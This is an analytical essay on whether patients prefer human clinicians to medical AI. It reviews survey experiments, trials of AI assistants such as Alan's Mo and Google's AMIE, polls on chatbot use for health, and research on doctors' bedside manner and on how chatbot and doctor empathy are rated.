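| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
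| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 points |

Suppose one visit has a clinician and an AI as good as a general practitioner, and another has no clinician but an AI better than a specialist. Compared with a visit with no clinician and a poor AI, the first gains 18.4 + 19.1 = 37.5 points and the second gains 32.5. Respondents should therefore lean slightly towards the first visit, despite its weaker AI. But if only the second visit's AI has FDA approval, that visit gains 32.5 + 11.1 = 43.6 points, and respondents should prefer it.

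These sums assume that the effects can simply be added together, so that a clinician adds 18.4 points whatever the AI is like. Bracic and her co-authors averaged over all the combinations, and they note that their method gives no insight into any particular one. A clinician might add much less beside an AI that outperforms specialists, since there would be fewer mistakes to catch, and the 5-point lead in the example could easily disappear.

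The result counts against the strongest version of the claim, that patients refuse to go without a human whatever they are offered. In about half the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so the whole effect has to come from the other half. There, people chose the visit with a clinician about 68% of the time. In the other 32% or so, they gave up the clinician for something else, which is what Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge meant by a compensatory decision.

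Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered more than anything else. This depends partly on where they started the scale. An AI worse than a general practitioner is frightening, so any improvement on it looks valuable. Moving from general-practitioner level to better than a specialist was worth only 13.4 points, less than a clinician was worth, and moving from specialist level to better than a specialist was worth 7.7. If patients come to take a very accurate AI for granted, further improvements may do less to tempt them away from a clinician than the main result implies. But "better than a specialist" doesn't specify how much better, and people might respond quite differently to an AI that makes half as many serious mistakes.

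Respondents may also have wanted the clinician for something besides a correct diagnosis. After each choice, they rated how much they would trust the diagnosis from each visit. An AI at general-practitioner level raised trust more than a clinician did, but the two had almost the same effect on which visit people chose. This was the only clear mismatch between trust and choice.

The respondents' own explanations offer little support for the idea that that extra something is comfort. When they explained their first choice, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician. Fewer mentioned "ease or comfort" than mentioned training data, FDA approval or the Mayo Clinic. But a person who writes "I want a doctor there" may want comfort without naming it. Results might also differ for a lump in the breast, because a rash is a poor test of how much people need comforting.

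In the experiment, all visits also cost the same, and nobody had to wait longer for a human, whereas real patients often have to pay more and wait longer to see one. Nobody could choose a visit without AI. The experiment therefore shows only how much AI quality people would give up to have a clinician in the room. The answers also date from December 2024, when fewer people had asked a chatbot about their health.

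Earlier experiments that Bracic and colleagues cite suggest that the preference for human doctors is fairly easy to change. In a 2023 experiment, Robertson and colleagues found that people were substantially more likely to choose AI when they learned that it was accurate, or when a primary care clinician nudged them towards it. Frank and colleagues found that people leaned towards an AI diagnosis if they trusted AI and believed that clinicians would overlook what was unique about them. That concern is usually raised about AI, but some patients evidently have it about human clinicians.

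### What happened when real services offered an AI

The French health insurer Alan has let its members ask a doctor medical questions by chat since 2020. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised test of Mo, an assistant that Alan built from several LLMs and added to this service. Over three weeks in autumn 2024, Alan offered Mo in 474 conversations, chosen at random from the 926 that were suitable. Mo restated the patient's concern and asked whether they wanted to start with Mo or wait for a doctor.

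Of these patients, 340 accepted, 81 declined and 53 didn't answer within 15 minutes. Alan's team reports an acceptance rate of 81% among those who answered, which is 72% of everyone who got the offer. Patients who accepted avoided only a short wait. Doctors in the comparison group took a median of 4.8 minutes to reply to a message, compared with 0.2 minutes for Mo, though patients may not have known how quickly doctors would reply.

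Patients who accepted Mo still had a doctor involved in their care. A general practitioner had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, could stop Mo at any point, and had to check in with the patient at the end. Patients were in effect choosing between a doctor in a few minutes and an AI immediately, with a doctor to follow. Even someone who would never accept care from an AI alone could sensibly choose the second option.

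Patients who used Mo seem to have been happy with it. They rated their conversations 4.58 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, compared with 4.42 in the comparison group, and 3.73 out of 4 for clarity, compared with 3.62. Scores were nearly identical for trust (3.63 against 3.65) and for feeling heard and understood (3.72 against 3.70). However, patients rated only 20% of the conversations, and the satisfaction question asked how useful the conversation had been. The doctor's check-in at the end could also have raised the scores for trust and for feeling heard.

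The supervising doctors also mostly approved of Mo, rating 95% of its 298 completed conversations good or excellent. They hid three of its 1,265 messages and flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Alan funded the study, and five of its authors work there and have stock options.

The patients were also a group likely to accept an AI. Their average age was 32, about two-thirds were women, and all were insured by Alan, which delivers much of its service through an app. In interviews, members' existing trust in Alan came up as one likely reason for the high acceptance. An older patient with no reason to trust the company might have chosen to wait the five minutes for a doctor.

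Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot for taking medical histories and suggesting diagnoses, has also been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited people with urgent care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received a transcript and a summary.

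Supervision was even closer than at Alan. A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen, ready to interrupt if the patient seemed in danger or distress, and talked to the patient immediately afterwards. No doctor had to stop a conversation. The supervising doctor added something three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming.

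Patients' eagerness to take part is hard to judge. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to join. Brodeur and his co-authors first paid participants $25 for the conversation, then raised the payment to $50 because recruitment was slow. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they tended to be younger than the practice's other urgent care patients. About a quarter of participants had used a chatbot for their own health before.

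AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of the 98 cases analysed. The match was among the first three in 75% of cases and came first in 56%. Three doctors decided the final diagnosis by reviewing each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment. Other doctors, who were not told which work was whose, rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses as similar in quality. They also found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

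The clinicians had more information than AMIE. They could examine patients, while AMIE had only a text conversation, and many of them had read AMIE's transcript first, so some of their good ideas may have come from AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. AMIE also ran on Gemini 2.5 models from 2025, so its accuracy is better treated as a minimum for what such a system can do than as a measure of current AI.

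A majority of patients rated AMIE favourably on all but two questionnaire items. Those two asked whether AMIE was honest and trustworthy, and whether patients were confident it would keep their information confidential. Many patients gave neutral answers to these, and fewer than 10% gave unfavourable ones. It seems people can enjoy talking to a system without having decided whether to trust it. In follow-up interviews with 20 participants, patients often called AMIE empathetic and human-like and said they felt understood, but they also worried about the privacy of their data and about using AMIE in complex or high-risk cases.

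Patients' general attitudes towards AI improved after the conversation and stayed higher after they had seen the clinician. This fits Inzlicht and colleagues' point that people become more open to AI after good experiences with it. But the improvement could also have other causes, because the participants were paid volunteers who had just talked to a friendly doctor, and there was no comparison group.

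Brodeur and colleagues also mention Hippocratic AI, a company known for AI phone calls to patients. Its agents do only low-risk, non-diagnostic work and can hand over to a nurse.

None of these services asked patients to do without human care. Of the 100 people who talked to AMIE, 98 went on to their appointment. One of the other two had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit, which state law required patients to take from within the state. The services also left out some of the patients for whom comfort matters most. Mo did not handle mental distress, and the Boston study excluded mental health complaints. High acceptance in these services is good evidence that patients don't mind starting with an AI, but much weaker evidence about whom they want when they are frightened.

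### Cost, waiting and embarrassment

In the same January poll in which only 42% were open to AI in their care, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reports that 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. If both figures are right, at least some people must accept AI when they control its use but not when a hospital does.

The 51% is probably too high, though. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults that finished less than a month before Ohio State's began. Only 25% had ever used AI for health information or advice. A Pew poll reported in April found 22%, according to *Polls* (2026). Half of all adults can't have made important health decisions with a tool that only a quarter had used for health. Ohio State's figure may cover only AI users, but Gallup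 estimates that about 70% of adults use AI, and 51% of that group is still 36% of all adults. Asking about specific decisions may also help people remember using AI. The true share is uncertain, and it would be unwise to rely much on the claim that half the country has already used AI instead of seeing a doctor.

In the Gallup survey, 59% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had done so to research something before seeing a doctor, and 56% to research something afterwards. Most of these people used AI in addition to seeing a doctor. Nearly half of users (46%) said it made them more confident when talking to a provider or asking questions.

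People who had recently used AI for health information did not trust it much. A third trusted the information, a third distrusted it, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. About one in ten said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Yet Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. People may treat a chatbot like a knowledgeable friend, whose suggestions are worth hearing but also worth checking. Whether people say they trust AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will use it.

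The gap between attitudes and use is especially clear when people are compared by income. In Pew's June survey, 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults. They were also far more open to AI handling prescription refills (86% to 59%). But poorer users are more likely to turn to AI because of cost. Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users had turned to it because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. The figure was 32% in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more.

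People who can't afford a doctor's visit may use a chatbot even if they would much rather see a doctor. Their chatbot use is therefore very little evidence of which they prefer, but it does show that they prefer a chatbot to no care. That may matter almost as much for the future of doctors. If AI takes over care first among people who can't afford a doctor, it could do so while most of them still tell pollsters they want a human.

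A similar mismatch appears between age groups. Adults under 30 have become more pessimistic about medical AI, and 45% now expect it to worsen patients' health, up from 29% in 2022. Among people 65 and older, 42% expect it to improve health and 26% to worsen it. Yet younger users are more likely than older ones to consult AI before an appointment (69% versus 43%). Younger people may be pessimistic because they know the tools better, or because they dislike what AI is doing elsewhere in their lives.

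Waiting also affects what patients choose. In the Gallup survey, 16% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not access a provider. Wolters Kluwer's *How patients feel about using AI in healthcare*, a survey by a company that sells medical information software, found that patients aged 25 to 34 saw AI's main benefit as getting an answer faster than by waiting for a doctor or nurse. Rural patients valued this more than urban ones. Few clinics can answer messages as quickly as Alan's doctors, but one that did might keep some of these patients.

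Of recent users, 21% had turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored, more than cited cost or lack of access. Of the reasons users gave, this one most weakens the claim about comfort, because these people had experienced human bedside manner and looked for something else. They are a minority of AI users and a smaller minority of patients.

In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI's advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, puts the number who have ever used AI for health advice at just over 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Even the lower figure means that millions of people skipped a visit in a single month. Some of them will have had only a cold, but others may have had something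 that a doctor would have wanted to see. AI can also have the opposite effect, as 26% of patients told Wolters Kluwer that they had sought care *sooner* after using it to look up a symptom or condition.

The evidence conflicts on whether embarrassment leads patients to prefer a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues cite interviews by Moore and colleagues with patients who had used a chatbot built into a health system's records. Some trusted it more because it was convenient and didn't judge them, particularly patients from groups with historical reasons to distrust the health system. In a similar study, patients were especially drawn to a chatbot for administrative or sensitive tasks. Some of AMIE's patients said they could get information without the intimidation or pressure they often felt in a clinic. But West Health reports that most recent AI users prefer a provider for sensitive conversations.

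"Sensitive" may cover two different fears. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that someone who fears being judged may find a chatbot easier to talk to. The belief that patients want a human is mostly about people who fear for their lives, such as a man who has found blood in his urine and thinks he is dying.

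## How much bedside manner differs between doctors

The man who thinks he is dying will probably see whichever doctor has a free appointment, and that doctor may be nothing like Chida's supervisor. To judge whether humans comfort patients better than AI does, we need to know what ordinary doctors are like. Researchers have questioned patients after consultations and have also recorded consultations, and doctors look considerably worse in the recordings than in the patients' answers.

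### What patients report

In *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?*, Howick, Steinkopf and colleagues (2017) pooled studies in which patients rated a practitioner on CARE, the ten-question empathy scale scored from 10 to 50. They left out practitioners who had received empathy training before being rated. The average score across 64 study groups in 15 countries was 40.48.

The average practitioner in the review scored about 4 per question, which means "very good" on the CARE form. But the scores CARE's developers had collected averaged 45.75, with only 5% below 40.72, so the review's average practitioner would rank near the bottom of that group. People can therefore cite the same average to make doctors look kind or cold, depending on the comparison they choose.

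Averages varied a lot between groups:

| Group | Study groups | Average CARE score |
|---|---|---|
| Allied health professionals | 5 | 45.3 |
| Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine | 5 | 43.0 |
| Medical students | 4 | 41.4 |
| Physicians | 39 | 39.7 |
| Australia | 4 | 44.9 |
| United States | 6 | 44.6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 43.1 |
| Germany | 7 | 40.7 |
| China | 6 | 40.6 |
| Hong Kong | 9 | 33.5 |
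| Visits of 10 minutes or more | 13 | 42.6 |
| Visits under 10 minutes | 9 | 34.9 |
| Mostly female practitioners | 6 | 42.8 |
| Mostly male practitioners | 6 | 34.9 |

Physicians scored lowest of the four professions, 5.6 points below allied health professionals, a category that includes physiotherapists. This weakens the claim that patients need *doctors* for comfort, since other health professionals seem to provide it at least as well.

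The other differences are harder to interpret because they overlap. Visit lengths are available for seven of the Hong Kong groups, and in five of them visits averaged under eight minutes, so the low scores there may partly reflect hurried visits. Patients in different countries may also use the scale differently.

The apparent advantage of female practitioners is uncertain too. When Howick and his co-authors included practitioners' sex and visit length in the same analysis, only visit length predicted the scores. But just eight studies reported both, and the estimated effect of having only female practitioners ranged from about 15 points worse to 17 points better, so the analysis could hardly have detected a real difference.

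In the same analysis, each extra minute of a visit was associated with a rating 0.26 points higher. If software that does the typing freed three more minutes for conversation, the rating would therefore rise by less than one point out of 50. This estimate assumes that longer visits cause better ratings, but Howick and colleagues acknowledge that empathic practitioners may simply spend longer with their patients.

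### How soon doctors interrupt

The well-known criticism that doctors interrupt after 11 seconds comes from *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, in which Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues analysed recordings of 112 visits to the Mayo Clinic and other practices in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Clinicians asked why the patient had come, with a question such as "What can I do for you today?", in 40 visits (36%). The share was 49% in primary care and 20% in specialty care, where the doctor may already have known the reason from a referral. Clinicians interrupted the answer in 27 of those 40 visits, after a median of 11 seconds, so only 13 of the 112 patients were asked and allowed to finish.

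The 13 patients who weren't interrupted took a median of 6 seconds. In a letter to the journal, Mohammed and Yeung (2019) argued that the study's interpretation contradicts itself, because if patients need 6 seconds and doctors wait 11, at least half of patients should have finished before the interruption. The objection fails because the two figures describe different patients. Patients with little to say finish before the doctor can interrupt, so the uninterrupted group is skewed toward short answers. Singh Ospina and colleagues also suspect that many of the short answers came from patients who had no concerns to report. They cite earlier research in which patients who could talk freely took an average of 92 seconds, so doctors can't expect to hear everyone out in 6.

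A better objection concerns what counts as an interruption. Singh Ospina's team counted even "tell me more about this pain" if the patient then left the original answer unfinished. In *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice*, Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues separated cooperative interruptions, which keep the patient's story going, from intrusive ones, which disrupt it. They counted 2,405 interruptions in videos of 84 consultations with 17 Dutch family doctors, or about 29 per visit. Of these, 83% were cooperative, 13% were intrusive and the rest were unclear. Patients interrupted more often than doctors, and while patients were describing their problem, their interruptions were more likely than the doctor's to be intrusive.

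The doctor interrupted first in 56% of the Dutch visits, after an average of 36 seconds, and 89% of these first interruptions were cooperative. Earlier American studies found averages of 18 seconds in 1984, 23 seconds in 1999 and 16.5 seconds in 2004. *Speaking and interruptions during primary care office visits* (2001) observed trainee doctors and found that patients spoke for an average of 12 seconds. The doctors in these studies seem to have interrupted sooner than the Dutch ones, but the studies didn't separate helpful interruptions from unhelpful ones.

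Failing to ask patients why they have come is probably worse than interrupting them. Singh Ospina and her co-authors cite a 2004 study by Dyche and colleagues in which doctors who didn't ask understood the main reasons for the visit 24% less well. This weakens Chida's argument that great physicians notice what matters before anyone has recorded it, because even a doctor who can do this loses much of the advantage by not asking.

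*Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) analysed newer recordings of real outpatient visits in India, conducted in Telugu, using an LLM to code the transcripts. The LLM's coding agreed well with that of two people on a small sample. The interruption rate, which counts the times a doctor cut off or redirected a patient's unfinished account, was 23%, although patients spoke more words than doctors did. The rate was 12% in Hindi consultations that clinicians had acted out with colleagues, and close to zero in conversations written entirely by an LLM. The comparison is rough because the languages and clinics differed, but it suggests that doctors behave better in role-play than in a real clinic, so studies that use patient actors may overstate how good their bedside manner is.

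### How often doctors respond to distress

Interruptions are a poor measure of comfort, because a doctor can let a patient finish and then ignore the fear in what they said. *A study of patient clues and physician responses in primary care* (Levinson and colleagues, 2000) examined how doctors responded to patients' emotions, using audio recordings of 116 routine visits to 54 primary care doctors and 62 surgeons in Oregon and Colorado. Just over half the visits contained at least one "clue", meaning a direct or indirect comment about the patient's emotions or personal life. Surgeons responded positively to patients' emotions in 38% of cases and primary care doctors in 21%, but they more often missed the opportunity.

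The surgeons' better result is surprising, given their reputation. This may be because most of the emotional clues in surgery concerned the patient's medical condition, which a surgeon can address by talking about surgery. In primary care, 80% of the clues concerned psychological or social problems in the patient's life.

Doctors may respond with empathy even less often when patients have more to fear. In 20 recorded consultations at an American veterans' hospital, people with lung cancer gave their surgeons and oncologists 384 opportunities to respond with empathy. The doctors did so 39 times, or about 10%. Half of these responses came in the last third of the visit, although patients had raised their worries throughout.

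Written messages show a similar pattern. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (Shetty, Gregor and colleagues, 2026) examined messages that patients of a Pennsylvania health system sent to their family doctors between 2018 and 2023. Of 1,100 messages, 576 contained an opening for empathy. Clinicians sent 483 replies to these, of which 64 (13%) expressed empathy.

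That figure probably makes clinicians sound colder than they were. Nearly all the openings were what Shetty and colleagues call statements of challenge, in which a patient describes a problem with or without showing emotion. Patients stated a feeling in only 100 of the 576 messages. A patient who writes that a rash has come back may be happy with a prescription and no sympathy.

Measured empathy also depends on whether a study counts consultations or individual worries. *The Use of Expectancy and Empathy When Communicating With Patients*, an observational study of advanced breast cancer consultations, counted consultations in which the clinician expressed empathy at least once. Clinicians showed understanding of the patient's emotions in 64% of them, but named the emotion in only 9%. A doctor who ignores nine worries and acknowledges the tenth scores 100% when consultations are counted, but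 10% when worries are. Audio recordings and transcripts also miss a nod or a hand on the shoulder, which might have comforted the patient more than a sentence would.

When doctors respond to a family's distress, they may hear things they would not otherwise have been told. *Characteristics of Physician Empathetic Statements During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences* describes a doctor who told a family that what was happening was a nightmare. A parent agreed, said their son wouldn't be leaving with them, and added, "I don't know what to do."

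### How much of a rating belongs to the doctor

If doctors differ in warmth, patients might be able to find a warm one by asking around, but whether that works depends on how much of a patient's rating reflects the doctor.

Roberts, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care*, analysed postal surveys from 7,721 patients of 105 family doctors at 25 English practices. Each patient scored the doctor's communication at a particular visit on a scale from 0 to 100. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex, ethnicity and health, differences between doctors accounted for 6.4% of the variance in these scores (a measure of how widely they spread), differences between practices for 1.8%, and everything else for 91.9%.

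The 91.9% attributed to "everything else" includes differences in how readily patients give full marks. It also includes real differences in how the same doctor treats different people, such as being patient at nine in the morning and curt by five in the afternoon. The 6.4% means that knowing which doctor someone saw is little help in predicting how they rated the visit. It doesn't mean that bedside manner is mostly in the patient's imagination.

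Averaging over many patients brings out the doctor's part. Suppose the total variance of single ratings is 1 and the doctor's share is r. The doctor's part is the same in every rating of that doctor, so averaging leaves it at r. The remaining 1 − r partly cancels out and shrinks to (1 − r)/n when n patients give ratings. The doctor's part of the variance in averages is then r divided by r + (1 − r)/n, which simplifies to

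reliability = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between doctors' average ratings are entirely luck, to 1, where they are entirely real. With r = 0.05 and 45 patients per doctor, reliability is (45 × 0.05) / (1 + 44 × 0.05) = 2.25 / 3.2 = 0.70, which many researchers regard as just about acceptable. With three patients per doctor, it is 0.14.

The formula fits the results of a Massachusetts survey, led by Dana Gelb Safran, in which 9,625 patients rated 215 primary care doctors. *Can teaching agenda-setting skills to physicians improve clinical interaction quality?*, which used a shortened version of the questionnaire, reports that the survey's reliability was above 0.70 with 45 patients per doctor. The doctor's share of the variation in ratings must therefore have been about 5% or a little more.

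One summary of the survey is therefore misleading. The Commonwealth Fund's *Measuring Patients’ Experiences with Individual Primary Care Physicians* (2006) attributes "the vast majority of the variability" in patients' experiences to doctors and practices. If doctors alone accounted for 60%, two ratings per doctor would give a reliability of 0.75, and 45 would be unnecessary. Doctors and practices account for most of the variance only when patients are left out and the comparison is with insurers and networks of practices.

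Figures from other countries are mostly similar. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, which used the Japanese version of CARE, found that the doctor's share was 9.5% and that 38 ratings per doctor were enough for a reliability of 0.80. In Norway, *Identifying patient and provider determinants of primary care experiences and outcomes* found a share of 9%. A smaller German study, *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication*, found about 8% for satisfaction and open communication, and no significant share for involving patients in decisions. The exception is *The association between the workload of general practitioners and patient experiences*, which covered 33 countries and attributed 36% of the variation in communication to doctors. Its questions or method of calculation may explain the difference, but most of the evidence points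 to a share below 10%.

Even this small share allows for meaningful differences between doctors. In the English survey, the standard deviation of all ratings was 17.8 points, so 6.4% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation between doctors of about 4.5 points. A doctor one standard deviation above average would score about 9 points higher than one equally far below. In Massachusetts, doctors' averages spanned more than 20 points out of 100, and in Norway they ranged from 52 to 87. Some of that range is due to chance, but with reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.8, most of the variation must be real.

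Three friends' recommendations are therefore almost no help in choosing a doctor. Published scores for a whole practice may not help much either. Roberts and colleagues found that high-scoring practices usually had only high-scoring doctors, while low-scoring ones often had a mixture. A patient unhappy with their doctor at a low-scoring practice might do much better with another doctor there, but couldn't learn that from the practice's score.

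### Most patients like their own doctor

Defenders of doctors can reply that patients are mostly satisfied, whatever the recordings show. The average communication score in the English survey was 87.5 out of 100, even though Roberts and his co-authors deliberately chose 15 of the 25 practices from the lowest-scoring quarter. In the 33-country study, national averages for communication ranged from 91.9 in Italy to 99.1 in Canada.

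These ratings are probably too generous. About half of the English patients didn't return the questionnaire. The practices had also removed terminally ill and recently bereaved people from the mailing list, which excluded many of the patients who most needed comfort. Howick and colleagues note that patients may give high marks to please their practitioner. British research mentioned in a news report in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, suggests that satisfaction surveys may not expose poor communication. Patients who disliked a doctor may also have left already, and those who stayed can compare the doctor only with others they have met.

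Still, the ratings are good evidence that most people find their doctor's manner acceptable. If a patient doesn't mind being interrupted, timing the interruption doesn't show that the patient needed more comfort. The ratings are weaker evidence that no one could do better, and they don't rule out an unhappy minority. That minority presumably includes some of the people who told Gallup that they had turned to AI after a provider dismissed or ignored them.

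### Time, paperwork and exhaustion

The evidence is mixed on whether lack of time explains poor bedside manner. Longer visits had better CARE scores, and in Singh Ospina's study, visits in which clinicians asked about the patient's concerns lasted a median of 35 minutes, compared with 27 for the others. Yet in the recordings from Oregon and Colorado, visits in which the doctor missed an emotional clue tended to be longer than those in which the doctor responded positively. Perhaps patients whose worry goes unacknowledged keep returning to it, or longer visits just give doctors more chances to miss a clue. Either way, responding to a worry doesn't seem to require a long appointment.

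How doctors spend their time may matter as much as how much they have. In *The extent of interruptions to primary care medical officers' consultations*, a South African study, finding or recording the patient's own information interrupted 93% of consultations. Doctors spent a median of 10 minutes on work that concerned the patient but didn't involve interacting with them. In *Identifying how GPs spend their time and the obstacles they face*, observers watched family doctors deal with pop-up messages that blocked other work until the doctor responded, which one doctor found especially draining.

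*Navigating Intercultural Medical Encounters*, a study of cancer consultations in Italy, found that colleagues also interrupt, with other doctors asking for advice and secretaries coming in for records. Oncologists over 40 were interrupted this way more often than younger ones, and the head of the department most often. Patients who wait to see the most senior doctor may therefore get less undivided attention.

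Singh Ospina and colleagues also suggest burnout and poor communication training as causes, but they measured neither. Burnt-out doctors might well have less sympathy to offer, which would fit Perry's view that empathy is tiring work. But finding patients difficult could also cause doctors to burn out sooner.

### Warm to some patients and not to others

A doctor's average score can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a doctor gets 90 out of 100 from 80% of her patients and 60 from the rest, because she is brusque with patients of another race or blames all of a fat patient's symptoms on their weight. Her average is 84, which a slightly reserved doctor who treats everyone alike could also get. Adjusting for ethnicity, as Roberts and colleagues did, allows for one group giving lower scores in general but can't show that a particular doctor treats that group worse.

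Recordings can show such differences more directly, but they conflict on whether doctors interrupt women more than men. The American trainees observed in 2001 interrupted women more often. Plug and colleagues found no evidence that Dutch doctors intrusively interrupted women more often than men, although male doctors were more likely than female doctors to interrupt intrusively. Both doctors and patients also made more intrusive interruptions when the patient was older.

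Language barriers add another difficulty. In *The Empathic Communication Analytical Framework (ECAF)*, Theys, Nuyts and colleagues study emotional communication in consultations with an interpreter. The doctor can respond to a spoken hint of fear only if the interpreter conveys it, and the interpreter must then convey the doctor's reply as well.

Good manners also differ between cultures. Shailya and colleagues cite a study of how 109 doctors in four countries told patients that they had leukaemia. American doctors were more likely to say so directly, while those in Argentina, Brazil and India more often broke the news gradually or told a relative first. A patient who has moved between these countries might find a conscientious doctor brutal or evasive.

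### Whether training helps

Better training is one of the defenders' main answers to poor bedside manner, and some evidence suggests it works. HealthDay's *Practitioner Empathy Interventions Can Improve Patient Satisfaction* (2024) describes a review in which Leila Keshtkar and colleagues examined 14 randomised trials of ways to increase practitioners' empathy. Patients' satisfaction seemed to improve, but the trials reported too little for the reviewers to say by how much. Five trials had a high risk of bias, and the other nine raised some concerns about bias. HCPLive's *Clinician Empathy Linked to Patient Satisfaction but Needs More Research* quotes the reviewers calling the poor evidence "a major barrier" to using the findings.

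The trials also had few practitioners, only 80 for 1,986 patients, or fewer than six per trial on average. If a trial compares three trained doctors with three untrained ones, a single naturally warm doctor in the trained group could make the training look effective. Surveying more of their patients wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same six doctors more precisely.

Singh Ospina's recordings came from trials of decision aids, which help doctors and patients discuss treatment options together. Clinicians asked about the reason for the visit in 34% of appointments with an aid and 37% of those without one. Doctors usually use a decision aid towards the end of a visit, after they have asked or skipped that opening question.

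## How chatbots and doctors compare in rated empathy

If doctors often don't address patients' fears, a chatbot may not need to be very good to seem kinder. Researchers usually test this by getting written answers to a patient's question from a doctor and a chatbot, then asking readers to score both for empathy without telling them who wrote which. Chatbots score higher in most of these comparisons. But their lead is much smaller in some of the studies that come closest to ordinary care, and when Google tested an AI system in live video consultations, human doctors were clearly ahead.

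### The forum study and the studies that followed

In the best-known comparison, published in 2023, John Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 195 questions from a public Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers' medical questions. Clinicians scored both sets of answers from 1 to 5, and gave a 4 or 5 for empathy to 45.1% of the chatbot's answers and 4.6% of the doctors'. Richter's 2026 review of this research, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reports that the clinicians preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

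Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, looked for every study up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals. They found 15 that used LLMs and material from real patients. In 13 of these, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. In the other two, both about dermatology, the dermatologists did better.

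Thirteen studies had results that could be pooled. These are not quite the same as the 13 that favoured chatbots, because the pool includes a dermatology study that favoured doctors and leaves out a cancer study that favoured chatbots. The pooled standardised mean difference (SMD) was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

An SMD is hard to picture, but it converts into a probability. Suppose that chatbots' and doctors' scores both follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, and that the chatbots' average is 0.87σ higher. Pick one answer of each kind at random and subtract the doctor's score from the chatbot's. On average the difference is 0.87σ. The two scores vary independently, so their variances add up to σ² + σ² = 2σ², which gives the difference a standard deviation of √2σ. The chance that it is above zero is then

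Φ(0.87σ / √2σ) = Φ(0.87 / √2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A random chatbot answer therefore beats a random doctor's answer about 73% of the time, and the doctor wins about one time in four. The two ends of the confidence interval correspond to 65% and 80%.

Howcroft and colleagues also describe the gap as roughly two points on a ten-point scale, which is right only if scores on that scale have a standard deviation of about 2.3.

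### An average of very different results

Results varied more between studies than the confidence interval suggests. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. The table lists all 13 pooled studies, with the same conversion applied to each.

| What patients asked about | Who wrote the human answers | SMD | Chance that the chatbot's answer scores higher |
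|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about care | Patient relations officers | 2.08 | 93% |
| General health, on Reddit | Doctors | 1.91 | 91% |
| General health, on a German website | Doctors | 1.44 | 85% |
| Blood test results, on Reddit | Doctors | 1.44 | 85% |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | 1.42 | 84% |
| Mental health, on Reddit | Mental health professionals | 0.97 | 75% |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and other clinicians | 0.83 | 72% |
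| Autism, on a Chinese forum | Doctors | 0.80 | 71% |
| Questions at an outpatient reception | Nurses | 0.79 | 71% |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | Doctors, nurses and other staff | 0.48 | 63% |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 | 54% |
| Messages to a dermatologist | Dermatologists | −0.99 | 24% |

The chatbots' largest advantage in rated empathy was over hospital staff who answer complaints, not doctors. In two other studies, nurses and mental health professionals supplied the human answers. The 73% is therefore an average over several professions, and the figure for doctors alone could be higher or lower.

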